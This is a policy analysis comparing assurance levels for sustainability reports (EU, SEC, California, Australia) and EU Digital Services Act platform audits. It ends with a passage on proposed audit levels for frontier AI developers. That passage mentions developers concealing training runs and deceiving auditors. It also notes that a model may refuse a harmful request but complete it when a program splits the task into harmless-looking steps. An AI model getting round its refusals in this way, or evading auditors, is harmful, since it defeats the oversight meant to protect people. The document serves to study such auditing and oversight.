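Between December 2022 and January 2025, the EU, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), California and Australia all adopted similar plans. Companies would start with limited assurance, and some or all would move to reasonable assurance a few years later, once their data had improved and assurers had more practice. The EU has since dropped the move to reasonable assurance, and the SEC has proposed withdrawing its whole rule. California's statute still sets a date for reasonable assurance, but its regulator is not yet writing rules for it. Australia has begun the limited assurance stage.

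### The case for starting low

According to the preamble to the CSRD, the EU's reporting directive, lawmakers wanted a gradual approach because there was no common assurance standard. Without one, auditors might have disagreed about what their work should involve, especially for forward-looking and descriptive information. Starting with limited assurance would also give the assurance market time to develop and let companies' costs rise gradually. The chair of Australia's auditing standards board describes a similar compromise in the foreword to Zhou, Simnett and colleagues' *USYD-Deakin-AUASB Sustainability Assurance Research Workshop* (2025). He writes that investors want reliable information, but companies and auditors need time to build skills and find staff.

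An invented example shows why the number of assurers matters. Suppose a country makes assurance compulsory for 1,000 companies, and its assurers can offer 900,000 hours in the first year. A limited engagement takes 600 hours and a reasonable one takes 1,800. The assurers could give all 1,000 companies limited assurance, using 600,000 hours, but could give only 500 reasonable assurance. If capacity grows by 20 per cent a year, they could give every company reasonable assurance in the fifth year.

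Poor data are a less convincing reason to choose limited assurance, since it requires the same criteria and access to records as reasonable assurance. A company without records for half its sites needs either more time before any assurance or a narrower scope. Starting with limited assurance helps more if the records exist but nobody has examined the controls behind them, because it requires much less work on controls.

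One drawback of the plan is that readers get the weaker check in the first few years of reporting, when staff are still learning which data to collect and errors are probably most common. The experiments on readers suggest that some would not lower their confidence enough to allow for this.

There is little evidence on how much practice assurers need. In one study summarised by Zhou and colleagues, researchers scored the breadth and depth of published assurance reports for 604 large companies from 2011 to 2017. Scores were higher after a company changed its assurer, so a new assurer does not always do worse at first. But scores tended to fall in the first year if the company had moved from a specialist to an accounting firm, which the researchers attribute to different methods and a learning curve. The scores reflect what assurers wrote about their work, not how many errors they missed.

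### The EU removes the second step

The CSRD made limited assurance compulsory from a company's first report. The European Commission was to adopt a limited assurance standard by 1 October 2026. It was also to adopt a reasonable assurance standard by 1 October 2028, but only if an assessment found the higher level feasible for both auditors and companies. That second standard would have set the date for the switch from limited to reasonable assurance. The directive did not define "feasible", so the Commission would have had to decide how many trained auditors, or how many companies with working controls, were enough.

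On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed the Omnibus I package, which amended several sustainability laws. According to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026), the package was part of a programme to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 per cent, and those of small and medium-sized companies by 35 per cent. The Commission expected this to make European companies more competitive without giving up the EU's climate goals. It dropped reasonable assurance specifically to reassure companies that the cost of assurance would not rise later.

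Directive (EU) 2026/470, which the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 9 December 2025, removes the Commission's power to adopt reasonable assurance standards. Limited assurance remains compulsory, and Accountancy Europe expects the requirement to stay at that level for the foreseeable future.

The Commission now has until 1 July 2027 to adopt the limited assurance standard, nine months longer than before. Until it does, member states can apply their own standards, so a French company and a German one can both meet the legal requirement even if their assurers followed different standards.

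The Commission made its proposal three and a half years before the deadline for the higher standard, when the first companies were only beginning to publish CSRD reports. Lawmakers therefore abandoned the second step before they could learn from experience whether companies and auditors were ready for it.

The Omnibus also exempted many companies from reporting. The original CSRD covered listed small and medium-sized companies and any company that exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in total assets. From the 2027 financial year, the directive covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. If the dairy group has 900 employees and a turnover of €600 million, it no longer has to report or obtain assurance.

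These exemptions weaken the case for keeping the remaining companies at the lower level. They are the largest companies, so they can best afford reasonable assurance. Many of them started reporting with their 2024 data and would have published four reports by October 2028. The Omnibus also requires that the EU's reporting standards produce verifiable information and give priority to numbers, which should make the reports easier to assure at either level.

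Supply-chain data will remain difficult. A reporting company may not ask suppliers with up to 1,000 employees for more than a voluntary reporting standard covers, and assurers must respect the suppliers' right to refuse requests that go further. Most of the dairy group's farms would have this protection. A company that reports the necessary supply-chain information within this limit counts as having met its obligation. The limit therefore changes the criteria, so if the group leaves out farm data it had no right to request, the gap is not a misstatement at any level of assurance.

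Before the proposal, investor groups, including the European association Eurosif, had urged the Commission to keep the substance of its sustainable finance rules. The Omnibus gave companies lighter rules and more certainty, because they no longer have to guess whether to start improving their controls for a reasonable assurance requirement that would apply only "if feasible". A fixed date for reasonable assurance would also have given companies certainty, while leaving investors with the stronger check.

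### The SEC's rule and its planned withdrawal

In March 2024, the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose climate-related risks. Larger companies also had to report their direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from purchased energy (Scope 2), if material. They would later need an "attestation report", the American term for an assurance report.

The dates depended on the class of company. A "large accelerated filer" is, roughly, a company with at least $700 million of its shares held by outside investors. These companies would have had to report emissions for financial years beginning in 2026, obtain limited assurance from 2029, and move to reasonable assurance in 2033. An "accelerated filer" has between $75 million and $700 million of such shares. These companies would have had to report from 2028 and obtain limited assurance from 2031, but would never have had to obtain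 reasonable assurance. The smallest public companies and many recently listed ones would not have had to report emissions.

Under this slow schedule, the largest companies would have published emissions for three years with no assurance required, and for another four with only limited assurance required.

None of these dates ever took effect, as the SEC (2026) recounts in its proposal to withdraw the rule:

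- On 6 March 2024, the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two. Opponents soon challenged it in several courts, and the cases went to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit.
- On 4 April 2024, the SEC suspended the rule until the court had decided.
- On 27 March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule.
- On 12 September 2025, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the formal process or defended it again. The judges said it was the SEC's responsibility to decide what happened to its own rule.
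- On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule. The public could comment until 3 August.

The rescission does not seem to be final. A November update on sustainability law by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) reports the latest events in California but no final decision by the SEC. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's proposals for public companies in early 2027. For now the rule remains in the SEC's regulations, but companies do not have to follow it.

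The SEC's main argument for rescission is that it never had the authority to adopt the rule. It says Congress lets it add to the required disclosures only within limits, and that dozens of pages of climate requirements for almost every public company exceed those limits. It also argues that even if the rule were lawful, it would be bad policy. Companies already have to disclose material risks, investors can ask for more, and in the SEC's view the costs are too high for the information some investors would gain.

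Supporters of the rule had argued that compulsory disclosure would make climate information more reliable and easier to compare between companies. After the SEC proposed repealing it, an official at the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, said the rule had been an important step towards consistent information on material climate risks, according to the Associated Press' *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, said the SEC was neglecting its duty to protect investors.

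Most of this dispute would have been the same if the rule had required only limited assurance, or none. If the duty to report disappeared, the assurance requirements would too.

The withdrawal would also end a modest but useful disclosure requirement. If a company voluntarily reported emissions in an SEC filing and voluntarily had them assured, the rule required it to disclose certain information about the assurance. This would have helped investors judge the assurance without requiring any company to buy it.

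### California: a fixed date and a cautious regulator

The California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (SB 253, 2023) applies to US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. As originally passed, it requires limited assurance on their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Assurance on Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, starts in 2030 at the limited level. The law also requires the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to ensure that there are enough assurers.

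CARB's guidance for the first reports, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), allowed companies to submit their 2026 figures without assurance, although the statute requires assurance. Companies that were not collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, could send a letter saying so instead of a report.

The rules needed to run the programme were also late. They took effect on 12 October 2026, less than a month before the first reports were due, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Foundational SB 253 And SB 261 Regulation* (2026). CARB had already moved the reporting deadline from 10 August to 10 November.

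Limited assurance should now begin in 2027. Jones Day's *SB 253's 2027 Rules Take Shape* (2026) describes the ideas that CARB's staff presented in July, ahead of a formal draft due in the autumn. Assurers could choose among five standards, including ISSA 5000, ISO 14064-3 and AA1000AS. According to the law firm White & Case, a company could obtain reasonable assurance instead of limited assurance.

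A choice of standards makes it easier to find an assurer, because accountants and engineers can both use methods they know. But it also makes the level of assurance harder to interpret. For example, the lower level in AA1000AS is "moderate", and readers would have to know that this can count as limited assurance under California's rules.

CARB also has to decide what the assurance must cover. The assurer will have to check the emissions figures, but Jones Day reports that companies asked whether the assurer must also check the accompanying explanations, such as which sites a company left out and how it filled gaps in the data. If the dairy group disclosed that it had estimated eight months of gas use at its powder plant, a reader would want to know whether anyone had checked the estimate.

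According to Mondaq, CARB has said that the rules it is now writing do not cover the 2030 requirement for reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Companies preparing for 2030 therefore have no detailed rules to follow. CARB cannot repeal the date, which is in the statute, but it could decide not to enforce it for a while, as it did with limited assurance in 2026.

A court could remove the date. Business groups challenged SB 253 and a related law on climate risks, SB 261, arguing that the laws violate companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to publish statements. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in the case on 9 November 2026. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains the decision, which is preliminary and concerns only which arguments are likely to succeed.

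Most of the judges allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to continue. They treated these figures as factual commercial information about a company's own operations, similar to a product warning. They also accepted studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent where such reporting was compulsory.

They held that the Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional because it concerns the conduct of many other businesses and has too weak a link to investment decisions. They reached the same conclusion about SB 261 as a whole.

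A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without its Scope 3 provision. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could also cease to apply. The law contains a clause meant to prevent this, according to the National Law Review's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). Either side could also seek further review.

Scope 3 figures, which fared worst in court, are also the hardest to assure because they depend on other companies' data. The judges' objection concerned the right to free speech, not the quality of the evidence, so a better assurance standard for Scope 3 would not answer it.

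### Australia: one disclosure at a time

Australia's largest companies must publish climate information for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025. Two groups of smaller companies follow, from July 2026 and July 2027. ASSA 5010, a standard the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) issued in January 2025, sets the level of assurance for each part of the climate report.

In a company's first year, the auditor gives limited assurance on governance, the description of climate risks and opportunities, and Scope 1 and 2 emissions. In the second and third years, limited assurance covers the whole climate report, including supply-chain emissions, scenario analysis and plans to cut emissions. From the fourth year, the auditor must give reasonable assurance on all of it. The last group of companies reaches this stage in financial years starting on or after 1 July 2030.

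The schedule widens coverage before it raises the level of assurance. Companies get an extra year before an auditor checks their scenario analysis, which may be new to them. Auditors immediately check emissions data, which many large companies have collected for years. The drawback is that readers of a first-year report must work out which parts the auditor covered.

In its fourth year, the AUASB's climate schedule requires reasonable assurance on scenarios and transition plans, which could be difficult. The AUASB permits only limited assurance on the assumptions behind Australian companies' published profit forecasts, and the assumptions behind scenarios and transition plans may be much harder to support. The auditor does not have to conclude on whether the plans will succeed, but the AUASB could still have kept these disclosures at limited assurance while raising the level for emissions.

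### The schedules side by side

The table shows the position in late November 2026. The SEC's dates refer to financial years beginning in the year shown.

| Law and companies or data covered | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Present status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, original CSRD | From the first report | After a feasibility assessment, with a standard due by October 2028 | The Omnibus replaced this path |
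| EU, after the Omnibus | From the first report | No requirement planned | Limited assurance standard due by 1 July 2027 |
| SEC, large accelerated filers | 2029 | 2033 | Suspended; SEC has proposed to rescind the rule |
| SEC, other accelerated filers | 2031 | Never required | Same |
| California, Scope 1 and 2 | 2026 in the statute, 2027 in practice | 2030 | First reports were due on 10 November 2026; litigation continues |
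| California, Scope 3 | 2030 | No date in the statute | Reporting duty probably unconstitutional, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| Australia, governance, risks and opportunities, Scope 1 and 2 | First year of reporting | Fourth year | Limited stage has begun for the largest companies |
| Australia, other climate disclosures | Second year of reporting | Fourth year | Same |

The time between a company's first emissions report and reasonable assurance is three years in Australia, four under California's statute and seven for the largest companies under the SEC's rule. No company has yet completed any of these schedules, so they provide no evidence about how long the limited-assurance stage should last.

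### Which reasons concern the level itself

Most explanations for the retreats concern the duty to report rather than the level of assurance. A lawmaker who wants to know whether reasonable assurance is too demanding needs to separate the two.

| Explanation | Effect on the duty to report | Effect on the level of assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A main reason for the EU's exemptions and part of the SEC's case | The Commission's stated reason for dropping reasonable assurance |
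| Legal authority | The SEC's main argument; free speech is the issue in California | None directly |
| Politics | Strong in the United States | Mostly indirect |
| Missing standards | Little | Helps explain why the EU started low, but not why it stopped there |

Cost is the only explanation lawmakers have given for the level of assurance itself. Reasonable assurance costs more than limited assurance, but how much more is unclear, and the relevant figure is the extra cost for companies still covered by the law. By exempting smaller companies, the EU had already avoided much of the total cost of moving to the higher level. The Commission's argument would have been stronger if it had compared the remaining cost with the errors that reasonable assurance might find.

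*Legal authority.* The SEC's argument and the Ninth Circuit's ruling both concern what a government may force companies to disclose, and neither depends on whether the assurance is limited or reasonable. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may even support good assurance, since the court allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting partly because the figures are factual. WilmerHale concludes that accurate, well-documented data have become more important for companies.

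*Politics.* The SEC approved its rule on a party-line vote. By May 2026, the commission's three members were all Republicans, according to the Associated Press. But a lawyer quoted in Semafor's *Trump administration rolls back climate disclosure rules* considers the retreat only partly political. Many companies had complained that the rule was too prescriptive and duplicated existing duties. He also thinks the rule could return under a Democratic administration. A multinational cannot base its plans on the SEC alone, since it may also have to report in California and the EU.

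When the EU adopted the CSRD in 2022, it had good reason to worry that auditors lacked a common standard. That reason was much weaker by February 2025, because the IAASB had published ISSA 5000, which covers both limited and reasonable assurance, three months earlier. The EU would still have had to adopt or adapt the standard, and few assurers had experience with it. These were reasons to allow more time, but they did not require the EU to remove the reasonable level.

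### Dates, conditions and the incentive to prepare

The EU made reasonable assurance depend on a later assessment, while the other three set dates. A condition avoids the risk that a date chosen years in advance turns out to be too early. But companies and assurers are more likely to prepare for a requirement they expect to take effect.

In the earlier example, assurers could give all 1,000 companies reasonable assurance in the fifth year if their capacity grew by 20 per cent a year. Suppose instead that they doubt reasonable assurance will be required, so they hire fewer people and their capacity grows by only 5 per cent a year. In the fifth year they would have about 1.09 million of the 1.8 million hours they need. A feasibility assessment would then find that the country was not ready for reasonable assurance, partly because assurers had doubted that it would be required.

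Setting a date for the second step does not protect it from a change of government. The SEC had set dates, and they would disappear with the rest of its rule. The EU changed its plan through new legislation, which could have deleted a date just as easily. A date still has some value while it lasts, because companies that have spent money on better controls have less to gain from repeal, and lawmakers have to delete a date openly. An unfavourable feasibility assessment, by contrast, could have ended the EU's plan without a vote.

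Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by setting a date for each type of disclosure to move to reasonable assurance and publishing in advance the only reasons that would justify a delay. These could include too few qualified assurers, or a high share of limited engagements in which the company could not supply the evidence. Scope 1 and 2 emissions would move first, because the evidence is mostly bills and meter readings. Supply-chain estimates could stay at the limited level for longer, or indefinitely. Since ISSA 5000 allows one report to contain both levels, companies could get reasonable assurance on some disclosures before all their data were ready.

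Critics of this approach could object that having several dates and levels makes the rules harder to follow, and that readers already struggle to tell two levels apart. Printing the level beside each figure would solve only part of this problem.

The EU will have an opportunity to reconsider. By 30 April 2031, the Commission must assess how well the amended directive achieves its objective, and it can propose new legislation if necessary. If Australia keeps to its schedule, its largest companies will have published two or three years of climate reports with reasonable assurance by then. The Commission could compare their audit costs, qualified opinions and corrected errors with those of European companies that stayed with limited assurance.

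## Reasonable assurance from the first year: audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU has dropped its plan for reasonable assurance on sustainability reports, but it has required that level for the largest online platforms since their first audit. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. Article 37 requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor each year to examine whether it met its obligations under the law, including a duty to assess and reduce risks to society. This is the closest existing test of high assurance over technology companies' risk management.

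### What the auditor has to conclude

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. It defines reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, much as the sustainability standards do. A sustainability assurer gives a conclusion on a report, but a DSA auditor gives one on the company's conduct, separately for each obligation:

- Positive: the company complied.
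- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company uses to measure its own compliance.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion on all the legal obligations, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. The rules have no equivalent of the "pervasive" test that separates qualified from adverse conclusions in sustainability assurance. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why.

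Companies must give the auditor access to data, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. They publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information.

### A request for a phased start

The Commission published a draft of the rules in May 2023 and received 44 replies. Mazars (2023), a large audit firm, proposed limited assurance for the first audits in 2024 and reasonable assurance from 2025. It argued that platforms and auditors would have a common understanding of the criteria by then. It also wanted the Commission or an independent body to write those criteria.

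The European Commission kept reasonable assurance for the first year, although some auditors and platforms had warned that a first audit at this level would be difficult. In the explanatory memorandum to the adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), it said that it considered robust audits a requirement of the DSA itself and wanted rigour "from the very start". Civil society groups had also asked for thorough and detailed audits.

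According to the memorandum, all the parties consulted proposed reasonable assurance. This is hard to reconcile with Mazars' reply, unless the Commission meant the level that audits should eventually reach.

The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, two months before the Commission adopted the rules. Many platforms also had little experience of building formal controls in these areas, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*.

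### The first two rounds

KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, analysed the published reports in *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The table shows the results, with the overall counts for 2024 calculated from KPMG's percentages.

| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
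| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact counts 18 negative reports in the first round, presumably because it includes the two services without an overall opinion. Two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published their reports by December 2025.

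The overall opinions look alarming mainly because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breached one obligation therefore receives the same overall opinion as one that breached thirty. Suppose a platform has 75 obligations and a 1 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47 per cent, so it would receive a negative opinion more often than not. At a failure rate of 6 per cent, its chance of passing them all falls to about 1 per cent.

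The conclusions on single obligations are more informative, but the apparent improvement should be read with caution. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. The second round also included four services audited for the first time. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but had the largest share of them in the second. This may partly reflect how KPMG counted, since Wikipedia's auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each one to every obligation in the article.

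Many of the negative conclusions concerned specific failures. Under Article 16(5), a platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In the second round, 43 per cent of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15 per cent in the first. KPMG found that common reasons for negative conclusions in the first round included missing IT controls, incomplete records and notices that platforms processed late.

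### Systemic risks and the platforms' own benchmarks

Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to public health and civic debate. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Neither duty has settled benchmarks.

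Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews how all 19 first-round audits dealt with these duties. Auditors mostly checked that the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk it identified to a measure, and had policies that broadly matched the law's formal requirements. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones.

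The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not suggest that any particular feature should already have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

The second round followed a similar pattern. On the duty to identify and assess risks, KPMG found that 32 per cent of conclusions were positive, 45 per cent were positive with comments and 5 per cent were negative. Auditors reached no conclusion in the remaining 18 per cent. On the much simpler duty to keep the supporting documents, 87 per cent were positive.

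Other parts of the law are also vague. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that the accounting firm EY, when auditing Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where available. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours and "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven violations in a year. EY's contract stated that the firm would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

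Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's interpretation of the law rather than with the law itself. He wants auditors to interpret the DSA themselves and accepts that they would sometimes disagree, as courts do. Auditors had told the Commission that setting their own criteria would be difficult and could make results less comparable. Both concerns are reasonable, but they support Mazars' request for common criteria more than they support leaving the definitions to platforms.

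The Commission's rules are also lenient about weak benchmarks. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about the benchmark, the preamble calls for a "positive with comments" opinion. Under ISSA 5000, unsuitable criteria would normally be a reason to decline the engagement.

An outside body can judge the substance of a risk assessment. In May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess its risks properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). It has since reached the preliminary view that Temu's measures are also ineffective. For example, Temu classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. An auditor that checked only whether Temu had a list of high-risk products would have missed this.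 However, the Commission can enforce its interpretation of the law, whereas an auditor's may later prove wrong.

### What auditors did with the algorithms

The DSA rules require auditors to analyse algorithmic systems, but to test them only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how this worked in four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. It compared the auditors' work on users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

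The auditors' methods varied widely. YouTube's auditors tested users' control over recommendations by comparing the system's output before and after changing a setting, but did not report how large the effect was. Facebook's auditors confirmed that users could find the setting and change it. TikTok's auditors said they could not obtain enough evidence on all the changes the company had made to its recommender systems during the year.

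The DSA bans advertising based on profiling if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted the age that users had stated. YouTube's auditors reported that the company distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but they gave no error rate and did not explain how they had checked.

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted limits to their work, while claims with little published support received positive ones. If this pattern is general, candour about such limits counts against a platform. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one platform and from public versions of the reports, which may omit technical detail. The sample also left out X, whose auditor had been more critical.

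Other evidence supports the concern about shallow testing. In its YouTube report, EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. EY went beyond reading policies and inspected code and documentation, but Holznagel found few signs that auditors had tested how platforms behave when people use them. He mentions campaigners' complaints that Facebook and Instagram do not preserve a user's choice to switch off profiling. EY did not raise the problem, although someone with an ordinary account could check for it.

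Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users. An auditor could create accounts with the same interests but different ages, record which advertisements each receives, and look for signs that the platform profiles the younger users. Auditors would have to repeat such tests during the year because platforms keep changing their algorithms.

### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35 even though the Commission was already investigating X over those duties. X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI found, for example, that X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, though it could also create risk because the posts stay up. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it.

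X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, according to Albert. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired the accounting firm BDO for the second round.

BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group. It advises auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

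BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) followed this approach. Ten of the 75 requirements were under investigation, including the main duties on systemic risk, and BDO gave no conclusion on them. It called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" and said it would otherwise have been positive with comments. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem but gave no overall opinion.

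For another 14 requirements, X reported that no relevant cases had occurred, and BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. These requirements included the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. X may have had no such users in ten months, but its report could also depend on how it defines "frequently".

The change of auditor does not prove that X was looking for a more lenient one. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so periodically. But of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. FTI's negative conclusions dropped out of the second-round percentages, which would have made the results look better even if X had not changed its practices.

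The industry group's argument has some merit, since an auditor should not claim to have enough evidence when it doesn't. However, an investigation is also a reason to look harder, because the Commission's rules treat outside warnings of risk as grounds for reasonable doubt, which triggers more testing. FTI's work shows that an auditor can reach conclusions on such duties, and it could warn readers that the Commission might have further evidence.

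### Real gaps or paperwork

KPMG's figures support the view that the audits exposed real failures and put pressure on platforms to correct them. Auditors found late notifications, missing records and controls that did not work. Platforms then made some fixes, and the second round had no negative conclusions on recommender transparency. The reports also disclosed some of the platforms' internal definitions, which researchers and regulators can now challenge.

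Albert and Holznagel give more weight to what the auditors left out. Albert warns that even a critical audit can turn a difficult social question into a checklist of documents and internal controls.

Both views fit the evidence, because they concern different duties. Auditors gave many negative conclusions where they could compare a platform's records with a fairly clear requirement, and few where the law requires judgement. Managing risks to public health is probably not easier for platforms than sending someone a notification, so the difference may reflect how easily auditors can check each duty more than how well platforms comply.

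### The third round

By 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir could look for common themes in the third round of reports (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). KPMG published its analyses of the first two rounds in the following January or February, so a comparable count for the third may appear soon.

The third round should provide better evidence on whether clearer criteria improve the audits. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users for their age is no longer enough. Auditors could use them to challenge a platform that relies on stated ages. But the guidelines are not binding, and Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, consider it uncertain how far platforms and auditors will apply them. The audits also cover additional commitments,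 including a code of conduct on disinformation, so the overall results will not be directly comparable with those of earlier rounds.

The Commission has begun a wider evaluation of the DSA and aims to finish it by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). It could use the evaluation to settle whether auditors may skip obligations under investigation.

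### A high level before the criteria exist

Mazars was right that the criteria were not ready, but a year of limited assurance would probably not have solved the problem, since it would have needed those criteria just as much. In the second round of audits, KPMG still saw a need for more guidance on Articles 34 and 35.

For duties with clear requirements, the high level of assurance seems to have been useful from the first year. Auditors had to obtain evidence and reach a conclusion on each obligation, and they found specific failures. For the open-ended duties, most auditors delivered less than the term "reasonable assurance" implies. An auditor who has checked only that a platform followed a process for assessing risks should limit the conclusion to that process and state the limit. Lawmakers can require a high level of assurance for this narrow conclusion while they develop criteria for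 the broader one.

Several differences limit how far these lessons apply to frontier AI developers. Platforms must comply with a law, and a regulator can fine them, whereas many AI safety claims refer to thresholds and procedures that the developer wrote itself. Auditors can observe much of what platforms do, for example by reporting illegal posts and timing the response, but the worst harms that AI developers try to prevent may never have occurred. An auditor may also need access to a model before its release.

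TikTok's auditors struggled to follow a year of changes to its recommender systems. An auditor of an AI developer could face the same problem with several models and frequent updates. The task may be easier in one respect, because an assurer can repeat a developer's capability tests, while platform auditors had no comparable measurement to check under Article 34.

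## Assurance of frontier AI developers today: proposed levels, laws and practice

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Until then, outside reviewers check developers' safety claims under terms they negotiate case by case. Some reviewers get a few days on site and others several months, and readers have no common scale for comparing the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed such a scale in January 2026.

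### Four levels of audit

The paper calls its four steps AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to trust the company. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals all of them, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

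| | AAL-1, "limited" | AAL-2, "moderate" | AAL-3, "high" | AAL-4, "very high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access (each level adds to the last) | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; inspections of sites at short notice |
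| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; review of documents | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the hardware itself; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
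| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
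| Readiness, as seen in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper three levels depend on investment, for example in ways to protect trade secrets during audits. The paper proposes AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three evaluators that could gain work if developers followed these recommendations.

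### When a finding about one system becomes a finding about the company

An auditor can be right about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms. The examples below use a hypothetical developer that sells a chatbot and uses the underlying model internally to write code.

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor finds that the chatbot is well controlled, but the internal coding version has much wider permissions and nobody outside the company has tested it.
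- Configuration drift: the auditor tests the chatbot in March, and in April the developer lets it browse the web.
- Unsafe combinations of safe parts: the model refuses a harmful request in a single chat, but completes the task when a program breaks it into ten steps that each look harmless.
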